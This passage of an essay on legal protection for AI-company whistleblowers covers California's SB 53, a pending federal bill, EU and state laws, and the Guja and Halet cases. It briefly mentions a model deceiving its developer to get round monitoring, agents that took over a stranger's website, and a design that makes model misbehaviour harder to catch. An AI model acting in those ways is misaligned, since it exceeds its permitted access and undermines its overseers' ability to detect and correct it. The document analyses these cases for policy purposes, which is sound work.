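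The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, mostly requiring actual death, injury or catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents hurt no one when they took over a stranger's website, the German-language wiki, so that incident would probably meet the definition only if they had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

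The public may not hear of an incident even when a company must report it. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is to publish only anonymised totals each year, starting in 2027. A company can therefore meet its reporting duty without telling the public anything. The incidents are then a shallower secret, because officials know about them, but an employee who thinks the public should know too has no violation to report.

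SB 53 requires more openness about published documents. A company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from them, but it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. This requirement is close to Thompson's second-order publicity. Readers can object to the reason for withholding a passage without seeing the passage, and an employee who knows the stated reason is false has something specific to report.

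Companies can still rewrite their frameworks. If a large developer drops a promised test, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. An employee can report a company that quietly ignores its promise, but a company that openly drops the promise and explains why has probably complied with the law, even if the explanation is weak.

### The pending federal bill

In May 2025, U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three of them Democrats, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at almost any employer. It divides what they can report into two categories.

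An *AI security vulnerability* is any security failure that "could potentially allow" someone to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The reporter does not have to show that the theft is likely or would be catastrophic. Aschenbrenner's memo about spies fits this definition closely. The bill would protect him for giving it to a supervisor, or to anyone else working for OpenAI who he reasonably believed could act on it. Giving it to a board member is a less clear case, because a board member may not count as working for the company. The bill would not protect him for sending a document to three outside researchers.

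An *AI violation* is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second half covers more than SB 53 does, because it has no minimum number of casualties and no list of ways a model must cause harm. The delusion-encouraging chatbot could qualify, as could the devastating cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical. But the employee has to point to an inadequate response as well as a danger, so a company working hard to reduce a known danger may not have committed an AI violation.

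The first half protects less than California's law because it covers only federal violations. A company that skips a test it promised under SB 53 breaches state law. An employee who reported this would have no federal claim unless skipping the test also left a danger unaddressed or broke a federal rule, such as the ban on deceptive business practices.

The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress and people with authority inside the company. Employees would first complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial if it had not decided within 180 days. Employees who won would get their jobs back, double back pay, and compensation that includes their legal costs. The bill also forbids retaliation in "post-employment" terms, which might stop a company from barring critics from its share sales after they leave. No contract could waive these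 rights or force employees into arbitration first.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by *unanimous consent*, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again. They may find more support then, because Democrats won both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), although the bill has Republican sponsors and was never a party measure. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the current proposals before passing anything.

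Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could matter as much to whistleblowers. Introduced in July 2026, it would require developers of frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider package it belongs to would override state laws on how companies build models, and that its Democratic co-author's office expects it to "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

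If both federal bills passed, hiding a reportable incident would become an AI violation, and an employee could report it to a member of Congress. If only the FRONTIER Act passed, Californians could still rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal law. Employees in states with weaker whistleblower statutes might have no protection for reporting the new violation.

### Trade secrets in a confidential report

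A law against retaliation does not by itself stop a company from suing over a trade secret. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. The immunity applies only if they disclose it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI).

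The word "suspected" allows for an employee being wrong, but the word "violation" is more restrictive. An employee who gives the attorney general a confidential design that is dangerous but lawful may have SB 53's protection against dismissal and still lack this immunity. SB 53 forbids a company to enforce a contract against such a report but does not mention trade-secret claims. The federal bill calls an inadequate response to a danger an "AI violation" but does not make that response illegal, so it is doubtful that reporting it would qualify for the immunity.

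A transparency duty can fill this gap. If the engineer suspects that the design in (c) contradicts the company's published framework, a confidential report is about a suspected violation and can include the secrets needed to explain it. The engineer can safely go to a lawyer first, because the immunity also covers disclosures to lawyers. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators, and the disclosure must be confidential, so the engineer cannot post the design online under its protection.

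### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois has a frontier AI law, SB 315, but employees there don't need it to be protected when they report a danger. The state's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. LawAI contrasts this statute with SB 53 because the Illinois statute applies in every industry and has no threshold for deaths or damage. If a developer breaches a duty under SB 315, employees can report that violation too.

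New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the act relies on existing state labour law for protection against retaliation. That law protects employees and contractors who report to a supervisor or public body an "activity, policy or practice" that they reasonably believe is unlawful or poses a substantial and specific danger. LawAI notes that a risk of significant harm to even one person can be enough. The word "practice" helps people who report institutional secrecy, because they can describe a routine without tying the report to one incident, but they must still connect the routine to a violation or a danger.

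The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, as well as the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 does not cover these colleagues and relatives, and LawAI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

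A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it. The information must concern a breach, which the directive defines broadly to include acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules as well as acts that are plainly unlawful. Reports may also concern breaches that are "very likely to occur" and "attempts to conceal such breaches". Someone who finds colleagues hiding a reportable incident can therefore report the concealment. Once the reporter shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation and the employer must prove otherwise.

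The directive has no separate test for dangers that break no law, so how much it protects insiders depends on the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce *systemic* risks, and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so an insider can often describe a danger as a failure to reduce a risk. If the directive's conditions are met, an insider may also lawfully disclose trade secrets. An engineer in San Francisco can also write to European regulators, but probably can't expect a European court to reverse an American dismissal.

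### The three facts under each law

The table assumes that the engineer is an employee with reasonable grounds, works for a company large enough for the relevant duties to apply, and tells a recipient the law recognises. It treats New York's duties as already in force.

| Law | (a) Skipped test | (b) Silence about incidents | (c) Design that is harder to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected, because the company broke its own framework | Protected if the company had to report the incidents, or if its silence made a statement misleading | Protected if the design breaks the framework; otherwise only for a covered employee who sees a danger from a catastrophic risk |
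| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected if the omission broke federal law or left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed | Protected if the silence broke federal law, or if the incidents reveal such a danger or a security lapse | Protected if the company failed to respond properly to such a danger |
| Illinois: general statute, with SB 315 | Protected if the omission broke a law or created a substantial and specific danger | Protected if the silence broke a law or created such a danger | Protected if the design breaks a law or creates such a danger |
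| New York: labour law, with the RAISE Act | Same tests as in Illinois | Same tests; the engineer can report the silence as a practice | Same tests as in Illinois |
| EU: Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Protected if the AI Act required the test or an equivalent | Protected if the incidents were reportable, including any attempt to hide them | Protected if the design breaches the duty to reduce systemic risk, or very probably will |
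| Unprotected under these tests | A broken promise that no law enforces and that endangers nobody | Lawful silence about incidents that reveal no qualifying danger | A lawful design whose danger is too remote or vague |

Fact (a) has the best protection, largely because SB 53 made a company's promise enforceable. Protection for fact (c) depends on evidence the engineer may not have, such as how often people caught the model misbehaving before the change and how often they do now. A fall from nine times in ten to five in ten would make the danger much more specific than a general worry about losing oversight.

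Disclosing fact (b) has the weakest legal protection. If the incidents injured nobody and the company never claimed to publish them, its silence may be legal. Delmas or Pozen could still explain why outsiders ought to know that such incidents happen, but under the American laws the engineer would have no protected way to tell them. European human-rights courts may be more willing to protect the disclosure, because they also weigh the public's interest in knowing.

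## Legal protection that depends on the public's interest in knowing

A statute such as SB 53 protects the engineer only if what they know fits a definition. A court could instead weigh the information's value to the public against the harm its release did, and protect the insider if the value was greater. The engineer would then be protected in reporting (b), the silence about incidents, without having to show a violation, and (c), the design that is harder to monitor, without having to show a minimum number of casualties.

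The European Court of Human Rights has developed this approach over several cases. It hears complaints that a European state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights, so an insider's complaint is against the state, usually because its courts have convicted them or upheld their dismissal. Article 10 of the convention protects freedom of expression, which states may restrict only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". The court has held that states must sometimes protect employees' speech against private employers too.

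### Guja's two letters

Iacob Guja ran the press department of Moldova's Prosecutor General's Office. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), prosecutors were investigating four police officers for ill-treating and illegally detaining suspects when the officers asked leading politicians for protection. Vadim Mişin, the deputy speaker of parliament, forwarded their letter to the Prosecutor General with a note that asked whether his deputy was "fighting crime or the police" and urged him to get personally involved and resolve the case in strict compliance with the law. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

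In January 2003 Moldova's president told law-enforcement officers to ignore pressure from public officials. A few days later Guja sent a newspaper Mişin's note and a second letter. The second letter showed that the interior ministry had rehired one of the four officers after an earlier conviction for abuses that included using violence to extract a confession. Guja admitted sending the documents, and the office dismissed him. Moldovan courts refused to reinstate him.

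The government argued that Mişin had simply passed on a petition, as the law allowed. The Strasbourg judges did not decide whether he had committed a crime. They thought his note might well have put pressure on the prosecutors, whatever it said about compliance with the law, and they asked six questions about Guja's disclosure:

1. Could he have told someone else first? An insider should normally go to a superior or another competent authority, and to the public only as a last resort. But Moldova had no procedure for such reports, and the Prosecutor General had known about the note for some six months without acting on it.
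2. How much did the information matter to the public? It concerned political control of prosecutors and the government's attitude to police brutality, which mattered a great deal.
3. Was it authentic? Nobody disputed that the letters were genuine.
4. What harm did the disclosure do? It may have badly damaged confidence in the prosecutors' independence, but the judges thought it more important for the public to learn about the pressure on them.
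5. Did he act in good faith? A grudge or a hope of profit would have weakened his claim, and the judges found neither.
6. How severe was the penalty? Dismissal was the heaviest one available, and it could frighten other employees into silence.

The European Court of Human Rights' press release, *Grand Chamber Judgment Guja v. Moldova* (2008), records that the court ruled unanimously for Guja and awarded him €10,000 in damages.

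Many of these questions resemble conditions that De George, Boot, and Kumar and Santoro set, but the judges consider the answers together, with no fixed order of importance. Even so, some insiders have lost because they ignored an internal channel they knew about and could not explain why. The court also looks at a person's actual working relationship rather than their legal status, so contractors and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 mostly leaves out, might qualify.

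### Halet and the LuxLeaks documents

Guja revealed something close to a particular wrong, whereas Raphaël Halet's documents came from a lawful business. Halet worked in Luxembourg for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which obtained advance agreements from the tax authorities for multinational companies. These agreements let the companies move income between their subsidiaries and pay tax at much less than the official rate.

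The European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) first describes another employee, an auditor it calls A.D. The day before he left PwC in October 2010, A.D. copied 45,000 pages, including 538 files of tax agreements, and the following summer he gave them to a television journalist. Halet saw the resulting programme in May 2012 and offered the journalist more documents. By the end of the year he had handed over sixteen, fourteen of them tax returns of well-known multinationals. In November 2014 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists put both men's documents online, and the affair became known as LuxLeaks.

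PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy. The country's Court of Appeal then applied the six questions from Guja's case. It acquitted the journalist and accepted that A.D. had acted as a whistleblower when he handed over the agreements. But it thought the tax returns Halet disclosed had given the public no essential or new information, so the harm to PwC outweighed their value. Because his motives were honourable, it dropped his suspended prison sentence and kept only the €1,000 fine.

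In February 2023 the Strasbourg court's Grand Chamber ruled for Halet by twelve votes to five and awarded him €15,000 plus costs. The majority reasoned that a public debate does not end with the first revelation, and that people sometimes have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. They also found that the tax returns were useful in a way the Luxembourg judges had missed, because few people can follow a complex tax agreement but anyone who pays tax can understand a tax return, particularly that of a well-known company.

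The majority also counted more harm than the Luxembourg judges had, including damage to PwC's clients, to professional secrecy and to the public's interest in preventing theft, but still found that the value of the information outweighed these harms. The majority noted that PwC did not seem to have suffered lasting damage and that its turnover had grown after one difficult year.

### When the hidden conduct is lawful

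The majority sorted the information an insider might reveal into three grades of public interest, and held that mere curiosity is never enough. The interest is strongest for information about unlawful acts, weaker for acts that are lawful but reprehensible, and weakest for a matter that "sparks a debate" about whether the public is being harmed. They described the third grade mainly in terms of how public authorities work, but added that information about companies can sometimes be of public interest too.

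The second grade already covered some hidden practices. The judges cited an earlier case about the Turkish armed forces' system for classifying journalists by whether they were favourable to the military. The third grade comes closest to protecting a disclosure of institutional secrecy, because the insider has to show only that people need the information to decide whether anything is wrong. The judgment quotes a 2015 report by the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who wrote that whistleblowing "may uncover hidden information that the public has a legitimate interest in knowing" even without specific individual wrongdoing.

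The ruling also changes where an insider may go. PwC's tax work was lawful and was its normal business, so Halet had no misconduct to ask his superiors to stop, and the judges accepted that he could go straight to a journalist. Oddly, this means an employee who discovers a lawful but controversial business can go to the press, while one who discovers a crime should usually tell a manager first. This makes some sense because a manager may stop a crime but is unlikely to abandon the firm's main source of income. But it allows the most public channel for some of the disclosures with the weakest public interest.

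Voorhoof (2023), in *European Court of Human Rights (Grand Chamber): Halet v. Luxembourg*, calls the judgment "highly protective" of whistleblowers. Four of the dissenting judges thought it protected too much, because "anything can fall into this category" of matters that spark debate, including a politician's bank balance. They also argued that the majority hadn't needed this third grade, since Halet had revealed reprehensible conduct. The majority never clearly said which grade his documents belonged to, so *Halet* is weaker authority than it first appears for protecting an insider whose employer has done nothing reprehensible.

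### The Tshwane Principles

By contrast, the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Global Principles on National Security and the Right to Information* (2013), usually called the Tshwane Principles, would guarantee protection for some disclosures and leave a court to weigh the rest. Twenty-two organisations and academic centres wrote the principles as guidance for legislators, and they have no legal force of their own. The Initiative's *Understanding the Tshwane Principles* explains that WikiLeaks' disclosures and the prosecution of whistleblowers had drawn attention to the lack of clear standards.

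The principles cover government employees and contractors, so they would apply to Manning and Snowden. They cover a private company's staff only to the extent that the company performs public functions or operates with substantial public funds. Most of an AI company's work would fall outside them, but a legislature could copy their design for AI companies.

Under the first part, an insider is protected from dismissal, prosecution and lawsuits if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information shows one of eleven kinds of wrongdoing, including crimes, human-rights violations, waste, and dangers to public health and safety. The insider may go directly to an independent oversight body. They may go to the public if such a body has failed to deal with the matter or does not exist, if reporting would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence, or if there is a serious and imminent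 danger. They must release no more than is reasonably necessary, and must reasonably believe that the public benefit outweighs the harm. Their motive is irrelevant unless they know the information is false. A public employee as interested in money as Merrell Williams, who copied the tobacco papers, could therefore be protected, though the Strasbourg court would count that interest against the employee.

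The last item on the list is the deliberate concealment of any of the others. Concealment is therefore a wrong in itself when it hides a danger to public safety, but not when it hides something merely debatable.

That would require the second part, a *public-interest defence* against prosecution, lawsuits or disciplinary penalties. A court asks whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. It considers how much the insider needed to release, what harm was done, whether the insider had reasonable grounds and tried the protected routes first, and how urgent the matter was.

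The two parts treat an insider's mistakes differently. Someone who reveals a listed wrong needs only to have reasonably believed that the benefit outweighed the harm, but for someone relying on the defence, a court must agree that it did. An insider who reveals lawful secrecy can therefore lose despite being careful and sincere. This is harsh, but it gives insiders a good reason to look for a listed wrong before relying on the defence.

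### Protection whatever the insider says

Some protections don't have to depend on what an insider reveals. The simplest is to ban companies from making or enforcing non-disparagement agreements. Former employees would know in advance that they could criticise the company, and no judge would have to decide whether the criticism served the public interest. The company would lose little legitimate protection, because confidentiality agreements would still cover its secrets and defamation law would still apply to damaging falsehoods. If this had been the law in 2024, OpenAI could not have asked Daniel Kokotajlo to choose between his equity and his freedom to criticise it.

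The rule should also forbid clauses, like the one in OpenAI's exit agreement, that require people to hide the agreement. A ban on cancelling vested equity would help too, but it would need to cover exclusion from share sales. As the Tshwane Principles recommend for public employees, no contract should be able to waive an insider's legal protections.

These limits don't release anyone from confidentiality. Our engineer could leave the company and call it reckless, but could not describe the incidents in (b) or the design in (c). The limits best protect general warnings like Jacob Coxon's. They would not prevent a company from dismissing a current employee for criticising it, or prevent the informal pressure the METR employee described.

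### Ten years to learn the answer

Halet finished handing over his documents in December 2012 but did not learn until February 2023 that he had been entitled to do so. Andreadakis and Kafteranis (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, describe a legal battle of more than ten years whose final outcome differed considerably from the earlier ones. Three Luxembourg courts and a seven-judge chamber of the Strasbourg court had previously ruled against him.

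The Grand Chamber praised the Luxembourg appeal judges for their diligence in applying the criteria one by one, but held that they had reached the wrong result. If experienced judges with all the evidence can get this wrong, an engineer deciding alone whether to speak can hardly be confident of doing better. The dissenters added that prosecutors would also struggle to know whom to charge.

A law that protects only disclosures about a violation or danger also has uncertainties, as employees trying to interpret SB 53 may discover. When such a law is clear about a lawful secret, it often gives the insider no protection. For someone in Halet's position, a chance of protection is better than none, as long as they don't mistake it for a guarantee. The greater risk is that people will read about his victory without learning that it came after a decade.

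One way to soften the consequences of a wrong guess is *graded protection*, which means a lighter penalty for insiders who narrowly fail the test. The Luxembourg judges tried this when they gave Halet only a fine. The Grand Chamber objected that even a small fine involves a conviction, which may deter others, but it had already decided that the balance favoured him. A lighter penalty still makes sense for someone who disclosed too much in good faith. The Open Society Justice Initiative's principles go further. Under them, administrative penalties such as dismissal would generally replace criminal ones. That would have made an enormous difference to Manning, but it would help an AI researcher less, because the researcher is probably more worried about losing a job and equity than about prison.

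Insiders would face less uncertainty if they could get advice before disclosing. Under the Tshwane Principles, public authorities should publish guidelines on what their staff may disclose and how, but general guidelines cannot settle a close case. An independent adviser, sworn to secrecy, could read the documents and give a written opinion before anything became public, and a court could treat an insider who followed it as having acted reasonably. This would also partly answer Sagar's complaint that leakers act without a mandate, because someone else would have examined the decision while it could still be reversed. But the law would have to let the adviser see lawful secrets, and American trade-secret immunity may not allow that.

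### Secrets that judges can't assess

The Strasbourg judges could see why a tax return would interest the public. They might find it much harder to judge what a competitor could learn from a page about a model's architecture. The Tshwane Principles observe that courts in many countries defer most to a government when it invokes national security, and judges may similarly defer to a company that says its rivals would benefit from a leak. They could also make the opposite mistake and treat a dangerous detail as harmless because they don't understand it.

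The Grand Chamber offered a partial remedy when it criticised the Luxembourg judges for describing the harm to PwC only in general terms. A court could require an AI company to explain who could do what with the leaked information, and an independent expert could assess the explanation, in a closed hearing if necessary. But Halet was helped by evidence that PwC's turnover had grown, and an AI case may have no equivalent, because it may never be known whether a rival copied a leaked design.

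### Does the balance reward larger leaks?

A test based on public debate could encourage insiders to release too much, because almost any page might inform a debate. In LuxLeaks, for example, Luxembourg's courts eventually acquitted A.D. over thousands of pages of tax documents because those pages had revealed the whole practice, but convicted Halet over sixteen documents because his had added too little to the debate. The Grand Chamber corrected the unfairness to Halet by recognising that later disclosures can add to a debate, but this could encourage others to keep disclosing more.

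The obvious reply is to require insiders to select what they release. Under both parts of the Tshwane Principles, it matters whether the insider released only what was reasonably necessary. The first part is fairly lenient, since someone who includes irrelevant documents is still protected against retaliation unless the harm outweighs any public interest in disclosure. The Strasbourg court has no separate rule on selection, but releasing more documents will usually do more harm, which the court weighs against the insider.

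Courts can also judge parts of a leak separately. A.D. took PwC's internal training documents along with the tax agreements, and his acquittal did not cover the training documents, although the judges imposed no sentence for taking them. A court that treated Chelsea Manning's releases this way could protect her disclosure of the helicopter video and the file on the detained printers without having to excuse the release of 250,000 cables.

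Choosing which documents to release is harder when the insider wants to show how common a practice is. Fifty of A.D.'s agreements would probably have proved that the practice existed, but not how many companies used it. An insider can sometimes solve this by releasing a sample with an index or count of the other documents, which also gives officials enough information to demand the rest.

### The engineer's facts in Strasbourg

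Suppose the engineer's company is in London, where the convention applies, and has broken no law. This example illustrates the *Halet* criteria and is not a prediction of how a court would rule.

The public interest in (b) depends on the incidents. If they affected people outside the company, and it kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, its silence might be reprehensible though lawful. If they affected nobody, the engineer would have to rely on the third grade and persuade the judges that it extends to a private AI developer. The long public argument over which incidents such companies should report would help the engineer's case by showing that the matter is controversial.

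Halet could go straight to a journalist because the tax work was PwC's normal business. Hiding incidents isn't an AI company's normal business, and its board could disclose them without giving up any revenue. The engineer should therefore probably raise the matter internally first, unless doing so would lead to retaliation or the company has already shown that it won't listen. The engineer also needs records, because the court has refused to find good faith in someone who relied only on a rumour.

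A description of the category with a rough count of incidents would embarrass the company but do little other damage. The full files might identify customers or reveal unrepaired weaknesses. Weighing the public's interest against the harm seems to favour disclosing the description, but could easily go against disclosing the files.

With (c), the public has a strong interest in learning that people may no longer be able to catch a model misbehaving. OpenAI's earlier admission of a similar effect in Astra would not defeat the engineer's claim, because a disclosure can contribute to an existing debate. The engineer might also have a better argument for going outside the company, since the court has allowed this when information concerns the very essence of an employer's activity, and a model's design arguably qualifies.

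But the court counts harm to everyone, not only to the employer. Other developers might copy the method, so publishing it would be hard to justify. Publishing only the measured fall in monitorability would be much easier to defend. If the measurement later proved wrong, the engineer could still have protection, provided they had checked it as carefully as they could.

If the company dismissed the engineer over either disclosure, the judges would count the severity of that penalty in the engineer's favour. They also consider penalties together, so the company's response would be harder to defend if the engineer faced a lawsuit or lost equity as well.

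## Who should receive each kind of disclosure

An insider reporting a particular wrong needs a recipient who can find out whether the report is true, order a remedy, and keep the insider's name from the people accused. When the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of Iacob Guja, who had given letters to a newspaper, it first asked whether he could have told someone else. The answer depends on what that person could have done with the letters.

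An insider reporting secrecy needs a different recipient from one reporting a specific harm. The managers who keep a secret already know the facts, but they are badly placed to judge whether they should go on keeping it, so the recipient has to be independent of them. The recipient also needs permission to see the secret, since otherwise the company can deny it, and must be able to publish it or make the company do so.

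No recipient has all of these powers. The table compares six of them, assuming an American AI company.

| Recipient | Can investigate | Can order a remedy | Can hide the insider's identity | Independent of the company | Can see secrets | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | In their own area | In their own area | Rarely | No | Most | Rarely |
| Board | Yes | Yes | If reports bypass executives | Partly | Yes | Yes, but it may not want to |
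| Regulator or attorney general | Yes, with legal powers | If a law applies | Usually | Yes | Yes, in confidence | Within legal limits |
| Embedded evaluator | Within the agreed access | No | If interviews are private | Partly | Except excluded subjects | Subject to redactions |
| Legislator | Best with a subpoena | Mainly by changing the law | Varies | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Journalist | Only by persuasion | No | By promise, with patchy legal support | Yes | Only what sources provide | Yes |

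A manager can often fix a problem faster than anyone else. If a safety test is missing, the head of testing may be able to run it within days. But the head of testing may be the one who decided to skip it, and can probably guess who complained.

Regulators can enforce only existing law. California's attorney general, for example, can pursue a company that broke its published framework, but can do little about one that legally withholds information. An agency may also be unable to share what it learns, as with the incident reports that California exempts from its public-records law.

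Legislators can change the law, and members of Congress can publish almost anything. In June 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers aloud at a subcommittee hearing and put much of the study into the record. The Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so, but that protection did not cover Ellsberg. Ellsberg had earlier given the study to Senator William Fulbright, who had the same protection but chose not to publish. A legislator needs a committee's backing to issue a subpoena, so OpenAI could leave many of Greg Casar's questions unanswered.

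### Reporting inside the company

According to the SEC's annual reports to Congress, about three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients who had worked for the company they reported had first raised the problem internally or understood that a supervisor or compliance officer already knew about it. The share varies from year to year. Campaigners often cite it more broadly, as the share of award recipients who had first tried to deal with the problem internally.

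So the figure does not show that three-quarters of whistleblowers complained to their bosses. It also leaves out everyone whose company fixed the problem, because they had no reason to go to the SEC. It is still evidence against the idea that whistleblowers usually bypass their employers, and it suggests that internal channels are worth considering even for people who distrust them.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge these channels at AI companies. In July 2025, AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, launched a campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It said that five of the six companies it was watching had not done so. The exception, OpenAI, had published its policy only after the row over its exit agreements. One insider told AIWI that even asking how the procedure worked felt uncomfortable.

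The campaign also wants companies to report how well their whistleblowing systems perform. That would be more useful than the policy alone, because a company can publish an excellent policy and still ignore every report it receives. A small company would have to publish its figures carefully, since an entry such as "one report, about model testing" might identify the reporter. The policy contains procedures rather than technology, so it is hard to see what legitimate secret publishing it would reveal.

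Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, describe a good internal channel. Ideally, the board would run it, so that executives and company lawyers could not control it. The insider could stay anonymous and would get monthly updates, and the directors would see reports and responses every quarter. Such a channel would suit the engineer's fact (a), the skipped test, very well. It would suit (b), the silence about incidents, only if the directors had not approved the silence.

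### The European order

The EU's Whistleblower Directive recognises internal, official and public disclosure. An insider may go to an official authority without reporting internally first and still have protection. But member states should encourage insiders to start with internal reporting if the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation.

The directive sets stricter conditions for protecting insiders who go public. It protects an insider who has already reported to an authority, whether or not they told their employer first, and seen no appropriate action in time. It also protects someone who goes public immediately because they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an official report would probably fail or lead to retaliation, for example because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

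The deadlines make these conditions workable. Ganz and Koch note that the recipient must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months, although authorities can take six months in justified cases. Without a deadline, an insider who has heard nothing for ten weeks can't tell whether the investigation is slow or has been abandoned.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. They can also answer the office's questions through an encrypted inbox, which is useful when the reporter has seen only part of what happened.

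The EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and order it to reduce a risk, and METR gives the office technical assistance. The office therefore has most of the powers that an insider reporting a breach of the AI Act would want it to have. Its whistleblower tool is less useful to someone reporting lawful secrecy, because the EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches.

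Ganz and Koch, who advised the office on its whistleblowing channel, do not recommend that American legislators protect public disclosure. They accept that international best practice protects it in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction, but call such protection "unprecedented in the US". That is an overstatement, because in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cutting marshals from overnight flights. But MacLean was a government employee, and Ganz and Koch are right that protecting the staff of private companies in the same way would be a much bigger change.

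### Matching the recipient to the content

Two insiders with the same complaint may need to take it to different recipients if only one of them needs confidential documents to make the case. Saunders's distinction between public facts, confidential information and trade secrets can help an insider choose a recipient.

Under the Right to Warn principles, an insider may raise the first two in public, but should first take trade secrets to recipients who must protect them. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly tell each other that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. A rival would learn nothing about how the AI works from a report of those conversations.

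Saunders also wants a report to reach the board and the outside recipients at the same time. A board can bury a report that only it receives, but will find that much riskier if it knows a regulator has the same document.

The independent body doesn't need any power over the company. Saunders imagines it announcing, without giving details, that it has received several confidential concerns and thinks the company is behaving irresponsibly on a certain issue. Outsiders would then know that there is something to ask about. They would have to take the body's word for it, so the body would need a strong reputation, which a few badly judged announcements could ruin.

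His categories also help answer the argument, which companies are likely to make, that almost anything about a model is a trade secret. By his definition, a trade secret must help someone replicate the system. A measurement showing that people now catch a model's misbehaviour less often would not normally do this, even if the company would strongly prefer to keep it private.

An insider who is unsure how to classify something can use Third Opinion, a service run by AIWI, to ask independent experts a question anonymously and without sharing confidential information. This works for a question like "would a test of this kind normally be necessary?" but not for one about an unusual design whose details are confidential.

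### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers evidence on how whistleblowers choose recipients in practice. Beri and Baker drew thirty cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered fifteen industries. They filled in 58 fields for each case from interviews, news reports and academic work, which usually took between 90 minutes and three hours.

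Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally and half externally, but at least 83% made their last one externally. Retaliation followed in 57–67% of cases (the range reflects cases where the record was unclear), and at least 43% of the whistleblowers suffered career damage. Four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and all of them got it, though two later lost it.

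The movement towards external recipients is the most relevant finding here, but the sample consists of thirty famous whistleblowers who all succeeded in getting their information out. An engineer who tells a manager about a faulty valve, and watches the manager replace it, does not become a notable whistleblower. The sample would therefore show people moving towards external recipients even if internal reporting solved nine problems out of ten.

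Beri and Baker acknowledge this limitation and point out that an earlier study, which did not select famous cases, also found whistleblowers moving outwards. That makes the pattern more believable, but an insider still can't tell from it which recipient is most likely to act. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar reports made to different recipients, including reports that failed, and also study problems that nobody reported.

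The sample is also small. Even if it had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, a figure of 50% could easily be eighteen percentage points too high or too low. Because the study records what wrongdoing each person exposed, it provides little evidence about people who reveal lawful secrecy.

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for a government office that would receive tips about AI:

- **Money.** Whistleblowers should receive a large share of any penalty, and penalties should be high enough that breaking the law doesn't pay.
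- **Safety.** The law should forbid retaliation, and people who face threats of violence should get witness protection. The office should accept anonymous tips and secure its computers against anyone trying to identify the sender.
- **Running the office.** It needs enough staff and funding. It should publicise itself through the press and compulsory training, and earn trust, perhaps with endorsements from officials and industry leaders. An advice service could help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

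The case for adequate staffing is strong. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people, and critics cited by Beri and Baker say that only 30 to 50 employees sift the tips. Only four of the thirty had used a process that could have paid them, so most of the evidence for rewards comes from elsewhere. Rewards paid as a share of a penalty would also do nothing for an insider who reveals secrecy that broke no rule, because there would be no penalty.

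### Evaluators who are already inside

An embedded evaluator could make some individual disclosures unnecessary. If an evaluator asks for every incident of a certain kind, an employee can answer as part of the job, without having to decide whether to become a whistleblower. The evaluator can compare the answer with what other staff say and ask managers to explain a decision. This removes much of the worry about insiders acting on partial information.

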